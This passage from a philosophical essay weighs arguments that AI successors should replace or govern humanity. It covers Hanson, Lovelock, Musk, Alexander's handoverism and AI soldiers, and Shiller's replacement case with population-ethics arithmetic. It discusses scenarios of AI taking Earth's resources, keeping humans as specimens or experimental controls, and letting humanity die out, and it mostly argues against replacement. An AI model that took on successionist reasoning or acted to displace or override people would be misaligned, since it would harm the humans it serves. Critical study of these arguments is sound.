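But it doesn't follow that we should step aside. Readers of the blog objected that calling AIs "descendants" can't make people care about them as they care about their children. And most parents would give a great deal to a child who was very different from them, but not the lives of their other children. Hanson himself says the descendants most worth indulging are those who do the least harm to our other descendants, and an AI that replaced humanity would do the greatest possible harm to our human descendants.

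### Would a successor last?

Hanson also values descendants more if their line can continue indefinitely. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), David Klotz questions whether general intelligence helps a line last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Small bodies and broad diets helped animals survive the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but there is no sign that intelligence did. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

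Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence. The problem would remain even if an AI had good values, because any mind that can transform its surroundings may do so in ways it can't predict. De Garis's war would fit this pattern well, since billions of people would die in a fight over whether to build something more intelligent than humans.

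The comparison with horseshoe crabs isn't entirely fair, because it sets a whole group of related species against a single one and picks some of the longest survivors. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and hardly any of them were intelligent. Only one species has had general intelligence in Klotz's sense, and it hasn't died out. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is too short to judge, and that a more advanced intelligence might be able to deflect an asteroid. A successor spread across many stars would also be safer than any animal on one planet.

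Suppose Klotz is right and the successor has a short life. The effect on the argument from knowledge depends on whether we value making discoveries or having knowledge. If humans would learn one unit a year for ten million years, and the successor learns a million units a year, it would match our total in ten years. Someone who cares only about discoveries might not mind if it then destroyed itself. But if knowledge is valuable while somebody has it, a successor that lasted a century would leave a universe in which nobody knew anything. Klotz grants that understanding may be valuable apart from its contribution to survival, but a mind still has to survive to go on understanding.

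### An AI that governs for us

In October 2026 Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten because critics were treating two views as one. He condemns what he calls "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. He finds plausible a second view, handoverism, which holds that humans should put their own interests first but may serve them best by giving well-behaved AIs positions of control.

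He argues that a government provides services, such as public order and help for the poor, and that it makes sense to automate a service if machines do it better. If robots collect the rubbish more safely than people, a city should use robots, and the same could be true of making laws. He asks readers to imagine an election between four leading American politicians and an AI that is wiser than any of them, can't lie and wants only to serve the public. He also describes a parliament in which each citizen has an AI that knows their views and negotiates and votes for them, though they can override its vote.

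In these proposals, the AI's knowledge is valuable as a means to better lives for people, and this is a reason to trust the AI with decisions. The argument therefore works only if people exist, whereas in the five-premise argument they are dispensable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects even this more modest use of superior knowledge. In a statement reproduced in *Being Against Handoverism*, he says that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts the claim, but says people shouldn't hand government over to an autocrat or an AI even if either would decide better or faster. If he is right, superior knowledge can hardly entitle an AI to replace us, since it doesn't even entitle it to rule us. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would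 first decide whether to build such machines at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else.

Alexander can say that voters would choose his AI president, so nobody would lose the right to self-government. His case for AI soldiers shows where this reply is weakest. Today a would-be tyrant needs the cooperation of soldiers and workers, who can refuse. Once machines do their jobs, a few officials could seize power without human help, so Alexander suggests building AI soldiers committed to democracy. He admits that relying on them would be harder to reverse than relying on human soldiers. If the machines later came to care more about discovery than about the people they served, those people would have no army to take power back.

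## Lovelock and Musk on why a knowing machine would keep humans

The British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) and Elon Musk have argued that machines devoted to knowledge would have their own reasons to keep humans alive. If either is right, premise 5 is false, because the world could have both humanity and the greatest knowledge. Lovelock thought the machines would need living things to keep the Earth cool. Musk thinks an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find people interesting.

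Lovelock is known for the Gaia hypothesis, developed in 1974 with the biologist Lynn Margulis, which treats the Earth and everything living on it as a single system that keeps itself fit for life. Resurgence's *The next evolutionary step* quotes the claim in his 2019 book *Novacene* that the planet gained "the capacity to know itself" 300,000 years ago, through humans. He thought this had happened nowhere else. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) argues that an earlier intelligent species would have built artificial minds that would have spread everywhere by now, and astronomers see no sign of them.

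Lovelock expected "cyborgs" to take over the work of understanding. By this he meant machines that design and build themselves, not people with implants. *Novacene* puts their speed of thought at 10,000 times ours. At that rate, one of our minutes would feel to them like about a week, which helps explain why Lovelock thought they would see us much as we see plants. He imagined cyborg scientists exhibiting live humans, as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

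The idea of a cosmos that knows itself adds little to premise 1. When a historian in Paris understands the history of Paris, it is the historian who understands it, not the city. We would still need a reason to think it's good that someone in the universe understands it, and good enough to make up for our absence.

### Keeping the planet cool

The Sun is slowly getting hotter. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock set the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47°C, compared with about 15°C today. Past that point the Earth would heat up irreversibly until it resembled Venus, and machines could not survive either. He considered this very unlikely in the foreseeable future, but he feared that a large asteroid or volcanic eruption could disable the Earth's cooling.

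Living things do much of that cooling. In the NZ Herald, Lovelock gives the example of a conifer next to a slate roof on a hot day, where the tree cools itself by evaporating water. Tiny sea organisms build carbon into their shells, so it ends up in chalk and limestone instead of in the air as carbon dioxide. Cyborgs that wanted to survive would therefore have to protect organic life, and Lovelock concluded that there would be no war between them and us.

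But the organisms in this argument are trees and plankton. Lovelock said in Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that humans' function is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", and his cyborgs would have plenty of intelligence. Humans also warm the planet. Lovelock blamed fossil fuels for about half of the rise in carbon dioxide since the last ice age. A machine that valued the Earth only as a cooling system would want forests and oceans, but might prefer that there were no humans.

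The machines' need for trees and plankton wouldn't last forever either. Lovelock wrote that they would need organic life "initially at least", and the most he hoped for us was a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the transition. Powell (2019) reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that Lovelock thought cyborgs might cool the Earth by covering large areas with mirrors. Later they might replace plants with silicon equivalents that generate electricity, and the oxygen we breathe would run out. Lovelock expected the age of the cyborgs to last about a billion years, but he didn't say how much of it would pass before they could do without plants. Thinking 10,000 times as fast as we do, they would do a million years' worth of human thinking each century.

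Machines could also leave the Earth. Musk predicted in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, citing a prediction market that put the chance at 19 per cent. But even if the move takes a hundred years, a machine orbiting the Sun doesn't need the Earth's oceans to stay cool.

Lovelock compared humans to photosynthesisers, which prepared the Earth for later forms of life. Photosynthesisers are still here, but animals need the oxygen they make, and his cyborgs wouldn't. He accepted the consequence, writing, "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die." He didn't expect the cyborgs to grieve for us, but he thought we should be proud as well as sad, because we would have handed on "the gift of knowing". So Lovelock rejects premise 5 only for a while. In the long run he expects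 cyborgs to replace us, which puts him close to de Garis's Cosmists, though he is much gentler about it.

### Musk's curious AI

Musk founded the company xAI in 2023 and presented curiosity as a way to make AI safe. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humans.

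Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe. If it is curious about everything, it will want to know where humanity is going, and it would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". Musk also thinks an AI would gain very little by killing us. The matter and energy we use would make only a few more robots, all much like the ones it already had, and it would "lose the information associated with humanity".

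This directly challenges the replacement argument, which assumes that K₁, the value of knowledge without us, is greater than K₂, its value with us. Let D be the value of what the successor can learn only from living humans, and C the value of what it would learn by using our resources for something else. Leaving aside what humans themselves know, K₂ is greater than K₁ whenever D is greater than C. Musk is probably right that C is tiny for a successor that has the rest of space. His case then depends on D, and in particular on whether the successor could learn the same things without living humans.

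Musk has kept to this view since. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that developers should build truth-seeking and curiosity into the foundations of AI. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, he expects such an AI to treat human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution and to watch us from a distance, as we watch chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume we could control an intelligence a million times greater than our own.

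His company's official documents are more cautious. The safety framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June describes the company's mission as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To prevent a loss of control, xAI plans to oversee its models, train them against deception and test them in sandboxes, rather than rely on them to find people interesting.

### Other ways to satisfy curiosity

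Patel's main objection to Musk is that although people are more interesting than rocks, an AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than people. Musk answered that extra robots would be copies of each other, but Mowshowitz points out that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans would almost never be the most fascinating of all the minds a superintelligence could build and study.

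Even if humans do interest an AI, it might not need many of them. A pollster estimating the share of people who hold an opinion to within one percentage point needs a random sample of about 9,600, however large the population. For the world's population, that is roughly one person in 830,000. A group that small would have no stock exchange or national politics, so an AI interested in societies would need more people, but it isn't clear that it would need eight billion.

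An AI that kept humans might not treat them well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns.

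Musk's chimpanzee example counts against his argument. People have put chimpanzees in reserves, but they have also infected them with human diseases in laboratories, and curiosity had more to do with the laboratories than with the reserves. The reserves exist largely because many people think chimpanzees matter, and curiosity alone doesn't make an AI think that humans do.

An AI might not need living people to learn about humans. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans, work out the basic principles and run simulations from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it keeping our brains in amber, or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. According to Huxiu's report on a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, Musk himself wants to store human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. This is a sensible precaution against an asteroid, but a better archive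 would also leave a curious machine with less to lose if the people who made it died.

An AI's interest in humans could also fade. Alexander guesses that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI would find intelligent lizards more appealing. At the speed Lovelock imagined, it could do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks.

An intelligent machine might not be curious about its predecessors. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?*, argues that every civilisation reads its ancestors' texts, but almost none except ours has systematically studied past societies through the objects they left behind. If most human civilisations did without archaeology, a machine with a far stranger mind might too.

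### What only living people could supply

The best reply to these objections is that living societies keep producing things nobody could have predicted. A perfect record of the world in 1900 would contain no jazz and no internet. Simulations might not predict such things either, because small errors grow over time, as they do in weather forecasts. A simulated humanity would soon diverge from the real one, so an AI that wanted to know what people would do next would have to leave them alone and watch.

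But the AI would have to care about our actual history. If it wanted to know how societies work in general, it would learn more from a thousand simulated histories than from one real one. The knowledge it gained from simulations would also score higher on Hurka's measure, which gives most credit to general laws and explanations. Musk's argument works only if the AI is interested in humans in particular, and an AI that wants to understand the universe could easily be more interested in general laws.

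Unpredictability also doesn't quite give Musk's AI a reason to keep humans. Nothing is harder to predict than a long series of coin tosses, and Alexander worries that an AI trained to seek complexity might replace humans with random noise. Mowshowitz adds that if the aim is to understand the universe, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. An AI with that aim could do better by making the universe simpler.

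A second reply is that extinction can't be undone. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose a successor would give up a billionth of its knowledge by leaving us the planet, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that humans will one day help answer a question it hasn't thought of yet. If the answer would add a hundred-thousandth to what it knows, the expected gain is

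1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000,

or ten times the cost. The numbers are invented, but they show how little the successor would have to expect from us. Humans might, for example, be its only evidence of what alien civilisations are like before they build machines.

This seems to me the strongest argument for Musk's conclusion, and it doesn't require the AI to find us fascinating, but it still falls short of what he wants. Stored genomes and a good archive would take even fewer resources than a planet and would let the AI make new humans if it ever needed some. Such caution also gives the AI a reason to keep a breeding population, but not to let anyone in it live as they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, free people are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths.

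They also doubt that anyone could build the AI Musk describes, since nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend. When xAI told its model Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". An AI may also seek truth only as a means to other goals. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, observes that people mostly want truths because they help with predictions, and contrasts this with a child who simply loves dinosaurs. An AI that wanted truths only for their usefulness would study us only while that served its other goals.

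Musk concedes that he is talking about probabilities and says it is better to try than not to. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answers that an international ban on developing superintelligent AI is another option.

### Being useful

Both arguments give humans only instrumental value. Lovelock's cyborgs would keep us at best as part of a cooling system, and Musk's AI would keep us as a source of data. British coal mines kept canaries until 1986 because the birds collapsed from poisonous gas before the miners did. The birds' suffering provided useful information, and the mines stopped using them when electronic detectors did the job better. Many miners had grown fond of their birds, but the mines didn't keep them for that reason.

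Humans can be useful and also matter for their own sake. A successor that recognised this would have a reason to spare us even after it had mirrors to cool the Earth and a complete record of our history. Musk sometimes seems to want such a successor. In the Tablet interview, he suggested that AI could aim to give humanity as a whole the greatest possible freedom of action. That goal would protect people who had become entirely predictable, but it doesn't follow from wanting to understand the universe, so somebody would have to give the AI that goal separately.

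## Shiller's case for replacement and the arithmetic of populations

The philosopher Derek Shiller, who now works at the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that once people can make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017). His argument depends on how well the creatures' lives go for them, not on how much they know. They could "appreciate the beauty of mathematical theorems", but they could also fall in love and write novels.

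Shiller makes two assumptions. One is that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He argues for this only briefly. Neurons seem to control our behavior, and artificial devices can do more and more of what neurons do. A creature built from such devices could therefore behave just as we do, and we would be under pressure to think that it had experiences too.

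The other assumption is that it will be fairly easy to leave our worst traits out of a designed mind. Evolution favoured what helped our ancestors survive rather than what made them happy, so we grow frail, want things we can't have and are cruel to each other. A designed mind need not inherit any of this. The assumption looks less plausible now than in 2017, because companies train AI largely on human writing, and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode suggests that they can't fully choose which human traits AI picks up.

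### What we owe to future people

Shiller's main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off if we can do so by making a fairly small sacrifice ourselves, even if this changes who will exist.

The last clause is there because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government can either protect the country's soil or exhaust it for quick profits. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the two policies will have produced entirely different people. If the government exhausts the soil, the people alive then will be poor, but they can't say the policy made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the other one. As long as their lives are worth living, the government seems to have harmed nobody, yet most people think it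 acted wrongly.

Shiller relies on that judgement. He thinks many people will accept a Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids us to benefit a little by harming future generations far more, whoever they turn out to be. His example is continuing to get richer from activities that warm the planet. He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle.

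Shiller argues that we can't reject replacement on the grounds that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, because that distinction doesn't hold when our choices determine who exists. We can't raise or lower the welfare of particular people in 2300, only determine which group will exist. A rule against lowering future welfare must then mean "don't choose the future with less welfare", which amounts to choosing the future with more. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects centuries later, so we could hardly do anything if only the bad ones counted.

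We can still accept one principle without the other. The people of 2300 could complain that they don't have enough to eat, and that those responsible knew this would happen. This complaint doesn't compare their lives with not existing. If the people of 2300 were humans with decent lives, they would have no such complaint, and digital minds that nobody had created couldn't complain about anything. On this view, we must not leave whoever comes after us in a bad state, but we don't have to produce the best possible successors.

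To get from his principle to replacement, Shiller borrows an idea from Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks that if artificial offspring would have better lives than biological ones, we should choose the artificial ones. He also needs a premise about resources, since otherwise we could have both. Effort, land, energy and raw materials are finite, and he expects them to support more welfare if we use them for artificial creatures.

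Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could die out through smaller and smaller generations, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. If each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to get from eight billion people to one. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, not that we would have a strict duty to do it, and he allows that a right to have children may leave the decision to parents.

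In a footnote, Shiller writes that it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that our imperfections make our lives better, since an achievement means more when we could have failed. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery or the ideal lifespan. Shiller also points out that parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that paying off their debts will mean more.

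A second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, because evolution didn't make our bodies easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and he expects artificial creatures to need much less.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, who mostly have similar bodies and goals. He adds that humans have destroyed much natural diversity, and he doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. But if our species' existence does have some value, he suggests keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities.

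This concession changes the thesis, because a species with a few small communities isn't extinct. The dispute is then about how many humans there should be. A small breeding population might satisfy someone who values *Homo sapiens* as a species, but it would not help people outside it who wanted to have children.

Shiller accepts that readers may take his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion counts against its assumptions. He sees three natural places to disagree. People might say that we can't build artificial minds or could never know that we had, which he calls "a very reasonable stance", although better science might one day undermine it. They might say that humans have an irreplaceable value, but the only candidate he can see is our being natural, and he thinks it arbitrary to make that a chief virtue. Or they might say that we owe future generations very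 little, a view he considers extreme. The resource premise, which he doesn't list, may be the weakest part of the argument.

### Ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. Suppose one future contains 10 billion humans, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, and another 1 trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 60. The welfare figures are invented, and a trillion is far more than anyone expects soon. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the true numbers could be many times higher or lower. He counts a system as a digital mind if it has visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether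 such systems feel anything.

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. The humans have 10 billion × 50 = 500 billion units of welfare and the digital minds have 1 trillion × 60 = 60 trillion, or 120 times as much. Nearly all of this advantage comes from population size, because there are 100 times as many digital minds but each is only 1.2 times as well off. If the populations were the same size, replacement would raise the total by 20 per cent, and it isn't clear that Shiller would call such lives "significantly better", as his thesis requires.

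The average view compares welfare per head, so it ranks the digital minds above the humans, by 60 to 50. If the humans live alongside the digital minds and take nothing from them, total welfare rises to 60.5 trillion, but the average falls to 60.5 trillion ÷ 1.01 trillion, or about 59.9. Strangely, the average view then implies that the humans make the world worse just by being slightly less happy than the digital minds, whereas on the total view they make it better.

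On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Creating the digital minds isn't an improvement, since they would have missed nothing if they had never existed. For the same reason, future humans who are never born lose nothing if humanity dies out peacefully. Such an extinction could harm only people alive now, who may be distressed at having no descendants. On this view, then, the digital minds' welfare is no reason to replace humanity, and doing so by force is wrong, but there is little reason to prevent a peaceful extinction.

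Few people accept the strict version of this view. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that it implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. They suggest that a weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight but not complete priority, may appeal to more people.

Now suppose that the trillion digital minds know as much as before but have no experiences, and that only conscious beings can have welfare.

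| View | 10 billion humans | 1 trillion conscious minds | 1 trillion unconscious minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 60 trillion | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | No average, since nobody has any welfare |
| Person-affecting | No reason to create them | No reason to create them | No reason to create them |

On the total view, replacement was 120 times better before, but now it would mean losing everything good. But someone who thinks knowledge is equally valuable in any mind has no reason to change their verdict, because K₁, the value of the successor's knowledge, is the same as before.

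Some theories of welfare don't require consciousness. If a life goes well when its owner's preferences are satisfied, an unconscious machine might have welfare, since it could have goals. But Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give a machine preferences that are absurdly easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Anyone who accepts that a trillion such machines would be better off than we are must think welfare requires very little.

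We may not know in advance whether the digital minds are conscious. If the probability is p, the expected total from replacement is p × 60 trillion, which exceeds 500 billion whenever p is above 1/120, or about 0.8 per cent. Someone who maximises expected welfare would therefore replace humanity even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that the machines feel anything, and accept a 99 per cent chance of a world in which nothing does. This seems a good reason to distrust the rule, because the large number of minds makes it almost irrelevant whether they are conscious, even though consciousness was supposed to make them valuable.

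### Do extra lives matter less when there are many?

The total view has a well-known problem even when everyone is conscious. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a billion people with wonderful lives, because the larger population has more total welfare. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the same way, a trillion digital minds with a welfare of 1 each would have more total welfare than 10 billion humans with a welfare of 50 each (1 trillion versus 500 billion).

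Thomas Hurka, whose account of knowledge gives most credit to general laws, also argues in *Value and population size* (1983) that adding people is worth more when there are few of them than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains that Hurka supports this with a comparison to endangered species. We go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species because there are so few of them, and perhaps the same holds for people.

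A simple formula of this type multiplies average welfare by n/(n + 10 billion), where n is the size of the population. The fraction is a half for 10 billion people and approaches 1 as the population grows. The humans score 50 × 0.5 = 25, and the trillion digital minds score 60 × 0.99 = 59.4. Replacement is still better, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 120. If each digital mind had a welfare of only 20, their total welfare would still be 40 times that of the humans, but they would score 19.8 on the formula, less than the humans' 25. Adding more minds could not make up the difference, because their score would never exceed 20.

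Hurka's own versions are more careful. Grill (2015) describes two of them in *Mänsklighetens undergång ur ett befolkningsaxiologiskt perspektiv*, a Swedish paper on human extinction. On the simpler one, doubling average welfare is always better than doubling the population. This is odd when only a handful of people are left and humanity is about to die out, so Hurka prefers a version in which extra average welfare also counts for less as people become better off. Both versions add up the value of the population at each moment over time, so how long humanity lasts matters to the total.

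If value depends on average happiness at each moment, it seems that we could improve the world by killing people who are less happy than average, such as the humans living among the digital minds. Hurka replied that any theory of population must be accompanied by rules against killing. A blog post, *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), objects that this doesn't go far enough, since we would still have to hope for lightning to strike people of below-average happiness. The post proposes averaging over whole lives instead. A person who dies early still counts in this average, and dying early makes their life worse, so their death lowers the average. Killing the humans would then make the world worse even without a rule against it.

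James Hudson criticised the basic idea in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*. Sider describes Hudson's example of a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone. On the average view, whether it was right to create the hermit depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they help to set the average. Hudson thinks this is absurd, and Hurka's theory has the same implication. In the formula above, adding 10 billion humans to the trillion digital minds lowers the score from 59.4 to 59.3, even though the humans are happy and harm no one.

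Sider shows that a theory can avoid the simple hermit case. His example ranks everyone with a life worth living from best off to worst off and gives each person's welfare less weight than that of the person above, so adding a good life always helps a little. He doesn't endorse this theory, partly because it gives the most weight to the best off.

Even if each extra life adds less value as a population grows, this may not protect humanity from being outweighed by a much larger population. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) examined two leading theories on which value diminishes in this way. If adding a good life doesn't make things worse, and given some plausible assumptions about how many people will ever live and how well off they will be, these theories must behave almost exactly like the total view. The weight given to each extra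 life can still fall, but so slowly that a trillion minds would count for nearly a hundred times as much as 10 billion.

Shiller cites Hurka for the claim that a token number of humans would be enough. The abstract of *Rarity and endangerment* suggests another explanation of why we protect the last members of a species, which is that they are needed to keep it going. That also seems to support a token population, if it can reproduce. But both explanations treat people as members of a species, and a parent who saves a child from drowning isn't thinking about how many other children there are.

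### Copying a mind and copying a theorem

If someone copies a happy mind with a welfare of 60, then on the total view, welfare doubles from 60 to 120. If the mind also knows how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, two minds now know the proof, but nothing new has been proved. Even a trillion exact copies would together know only what one of them knows.

Welfare adds up across minds, but what several minds know together depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. If A is the set of truths that one mind knows and B the set that another knows, the number they know together is

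|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|,

where |A ∩ B| is the number known to both. Two minds that each know 100 truths and share 90 of them know 110 together. An exact copy shares all 100, so it adds none. The successor's numbers therefore can't multiply the value of its knowledge by a trillion, as they might multiply the value of its happiness.

An advocate could count every instance of knowing separately, much as Hurka does. This has some appeal, because teaching a class about evolution seems to do some good even though biologists already know about evolution. But this way of counting is awkward for the advocate. Copying a file is much quicker than finding a proof, so a successor might produce the most value by giving up research and filling its computers with copies of one well-informed mind.

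More minds can still make more discoveries, since even copies that start with the same knowledge can work on different problems. In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) complains that discussions of population growth often dwell on its costs and ignore what the extra people contribute. But extra minds add to knowledge only if they discover different things. The trillionth mathematician may only rediscover what others have already proved, even though, on the total view, the trillionth happy mind adds as much value as the first.

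Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. Shiller's 2026 report raises a similar problem, because one model on one group of chips might serve as a hundred people's virtual friends. He counts these as a hundred minds because he is interested in the roles they play. If there is only one subject, a total-view calculation that uses his count would overstate its welfare a hundredfold.

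### Super-beneficiaries and super-knowers

Successors could also outweigh us even if there were few of them. Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice ourselves to them. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being, and they describe nine ways in which digital minds might be like this.

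If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in one year.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider how good a digital mind's experiences could be. They suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose everything within moments in a fire, while no single meal matters that much. A designed mind could have pleasures as intense as our worst agonies. They also list knowledge among several objective goods that a superintelligent machine could have to a degree no human could match.

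*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper confuses the claim that a single digital mind could outweigh us with the claim that many together could. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first item on its list of ways digital minds could qualify is fast reproduction, which would only make them outweigh us as a group. The difference matters more for knowledge than for welfare, because a group of copies knows no more than one of its members.

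Imagine a super-knower, a being that turns resources into knowledge better than anyone else. A megawatt of power is enough for about 400 people at the world's average rate of energy use. Suppose the super-knower could use the same megawatt to prove ten new theorems a day. An argument like Nozick's would imply that we should cut off the 400 people's power and give it to the super-knower.

A super-beneficiary has a claim to the megawatt because its life goes worse without it, and we would have to explain to it why 400 people came first. A super-knower without feelings or wants has no such claim, so the only reason to give it the megawatt is that its theorems would be good for the world. If it does enjoy discovering things, much of its claim comes from that enjoyment, which makes it partly a super-beneficiary. So the case for giving everything to a super-knower is weaker than the case for giving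 everything to Nozick's monster, which many philosophers already regard as an objection to utilitarianism.

Shulman and Bostrom also separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from the question of how to treat them once they exist. A person-affecting view gives no reason to create them, and it gives a reason not to if they would take resources from people alive now. Once they exist, they are people whom our choices can make better or worse off. On a simple utilitarian view, we should then give them everything and let humanity die out when humans are no longer useful.

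### What would it cost to keep us?

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all. Our share is therefore

2 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1/8,500 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and

2 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1/19,000,000,000,000 of the Sun's output.

Suppose a super-knower has collectors around the Sun and learns in proportion to the energy it uses. If it gave up one part in 19 trillion of that energy, it would lose about 28 minutes of research over a billion years.

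This figure understates what we need, because 20 terawatts doesn't include the sunlight that grows our food and drives the weather. If the super-knower left us all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, or a little over five months' worth in a billion years. The Earth is also about a 450th of the combined mass of the planets, so leaving it to us would be a greater loss to a machine short of building material than to one short of energy. The loss would be greatest at the beginning, when the machine still depended on power stations on Earth and people were using most of the electricity.

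These numbers create a problem for Shiller's argument. His resource premise is about one planet, where humans use a lot of the resources. But the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we can greatly improve the future. If digital minds can use the rest of the Sun's energy, the alternative to replacement is a future that includes both them and us. Ending humanity would improve that future by less than a billionth, even if we count human lives as worth nothing, so the principle gives us no reason to do it.

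A strict maximiser of knowledge would still take the Earth, because it chooses whichever option contains the most knowledge, even if the gain is only 28 minutes of research. It gives human lives no weight except for what they add to its knowledge. It might leave us alone for a while if removing us would use up more than it gained, but that would only delay our removal.

Strict total utilitarianism is also a maximising theory, meaning that it always requires the best outcome. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to super-beneficiaries with giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving humans 0.01 per cent, which is close to our energy use as a share of the Earth's sunlight. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good, but the strict theory would still rule it out.

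Most other moral theories would not require humanity to give up its share. Under many of them, it is generous to give away what you own but wrong to take what belongs to others. On a person-affecting view that gives extra weight to existing people, their lives would easily matter more than a tiny gain to the successor. Someone who thinks the total view is probably but not certainly right also has good reason to set something aside for humans, since doing so sacrifices so little value by that view's own standard. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the compromise could also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

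They think such an agreement would be much harder to keep than to describe. Minds that thought faster than humans would outnumber them and could always find another use for the Earth. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that are well off and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design the next generation. Those minds would have to care about something besides maximising welfare or knowledge, or they would have the same reason as everyone else to break the agreement.

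## Page's charge of speciesism and the moral status of a better knower

In Shiller's argument, digital minds outweigh humans because they are happier or more numerous. A successionist could also claim that a superior mind matters more than a human even when both have the same amount of welfare at stake. Larry Page may have meant something like this when he called Elon Musk a speciesist, but we know what he said only from other people's accounts.

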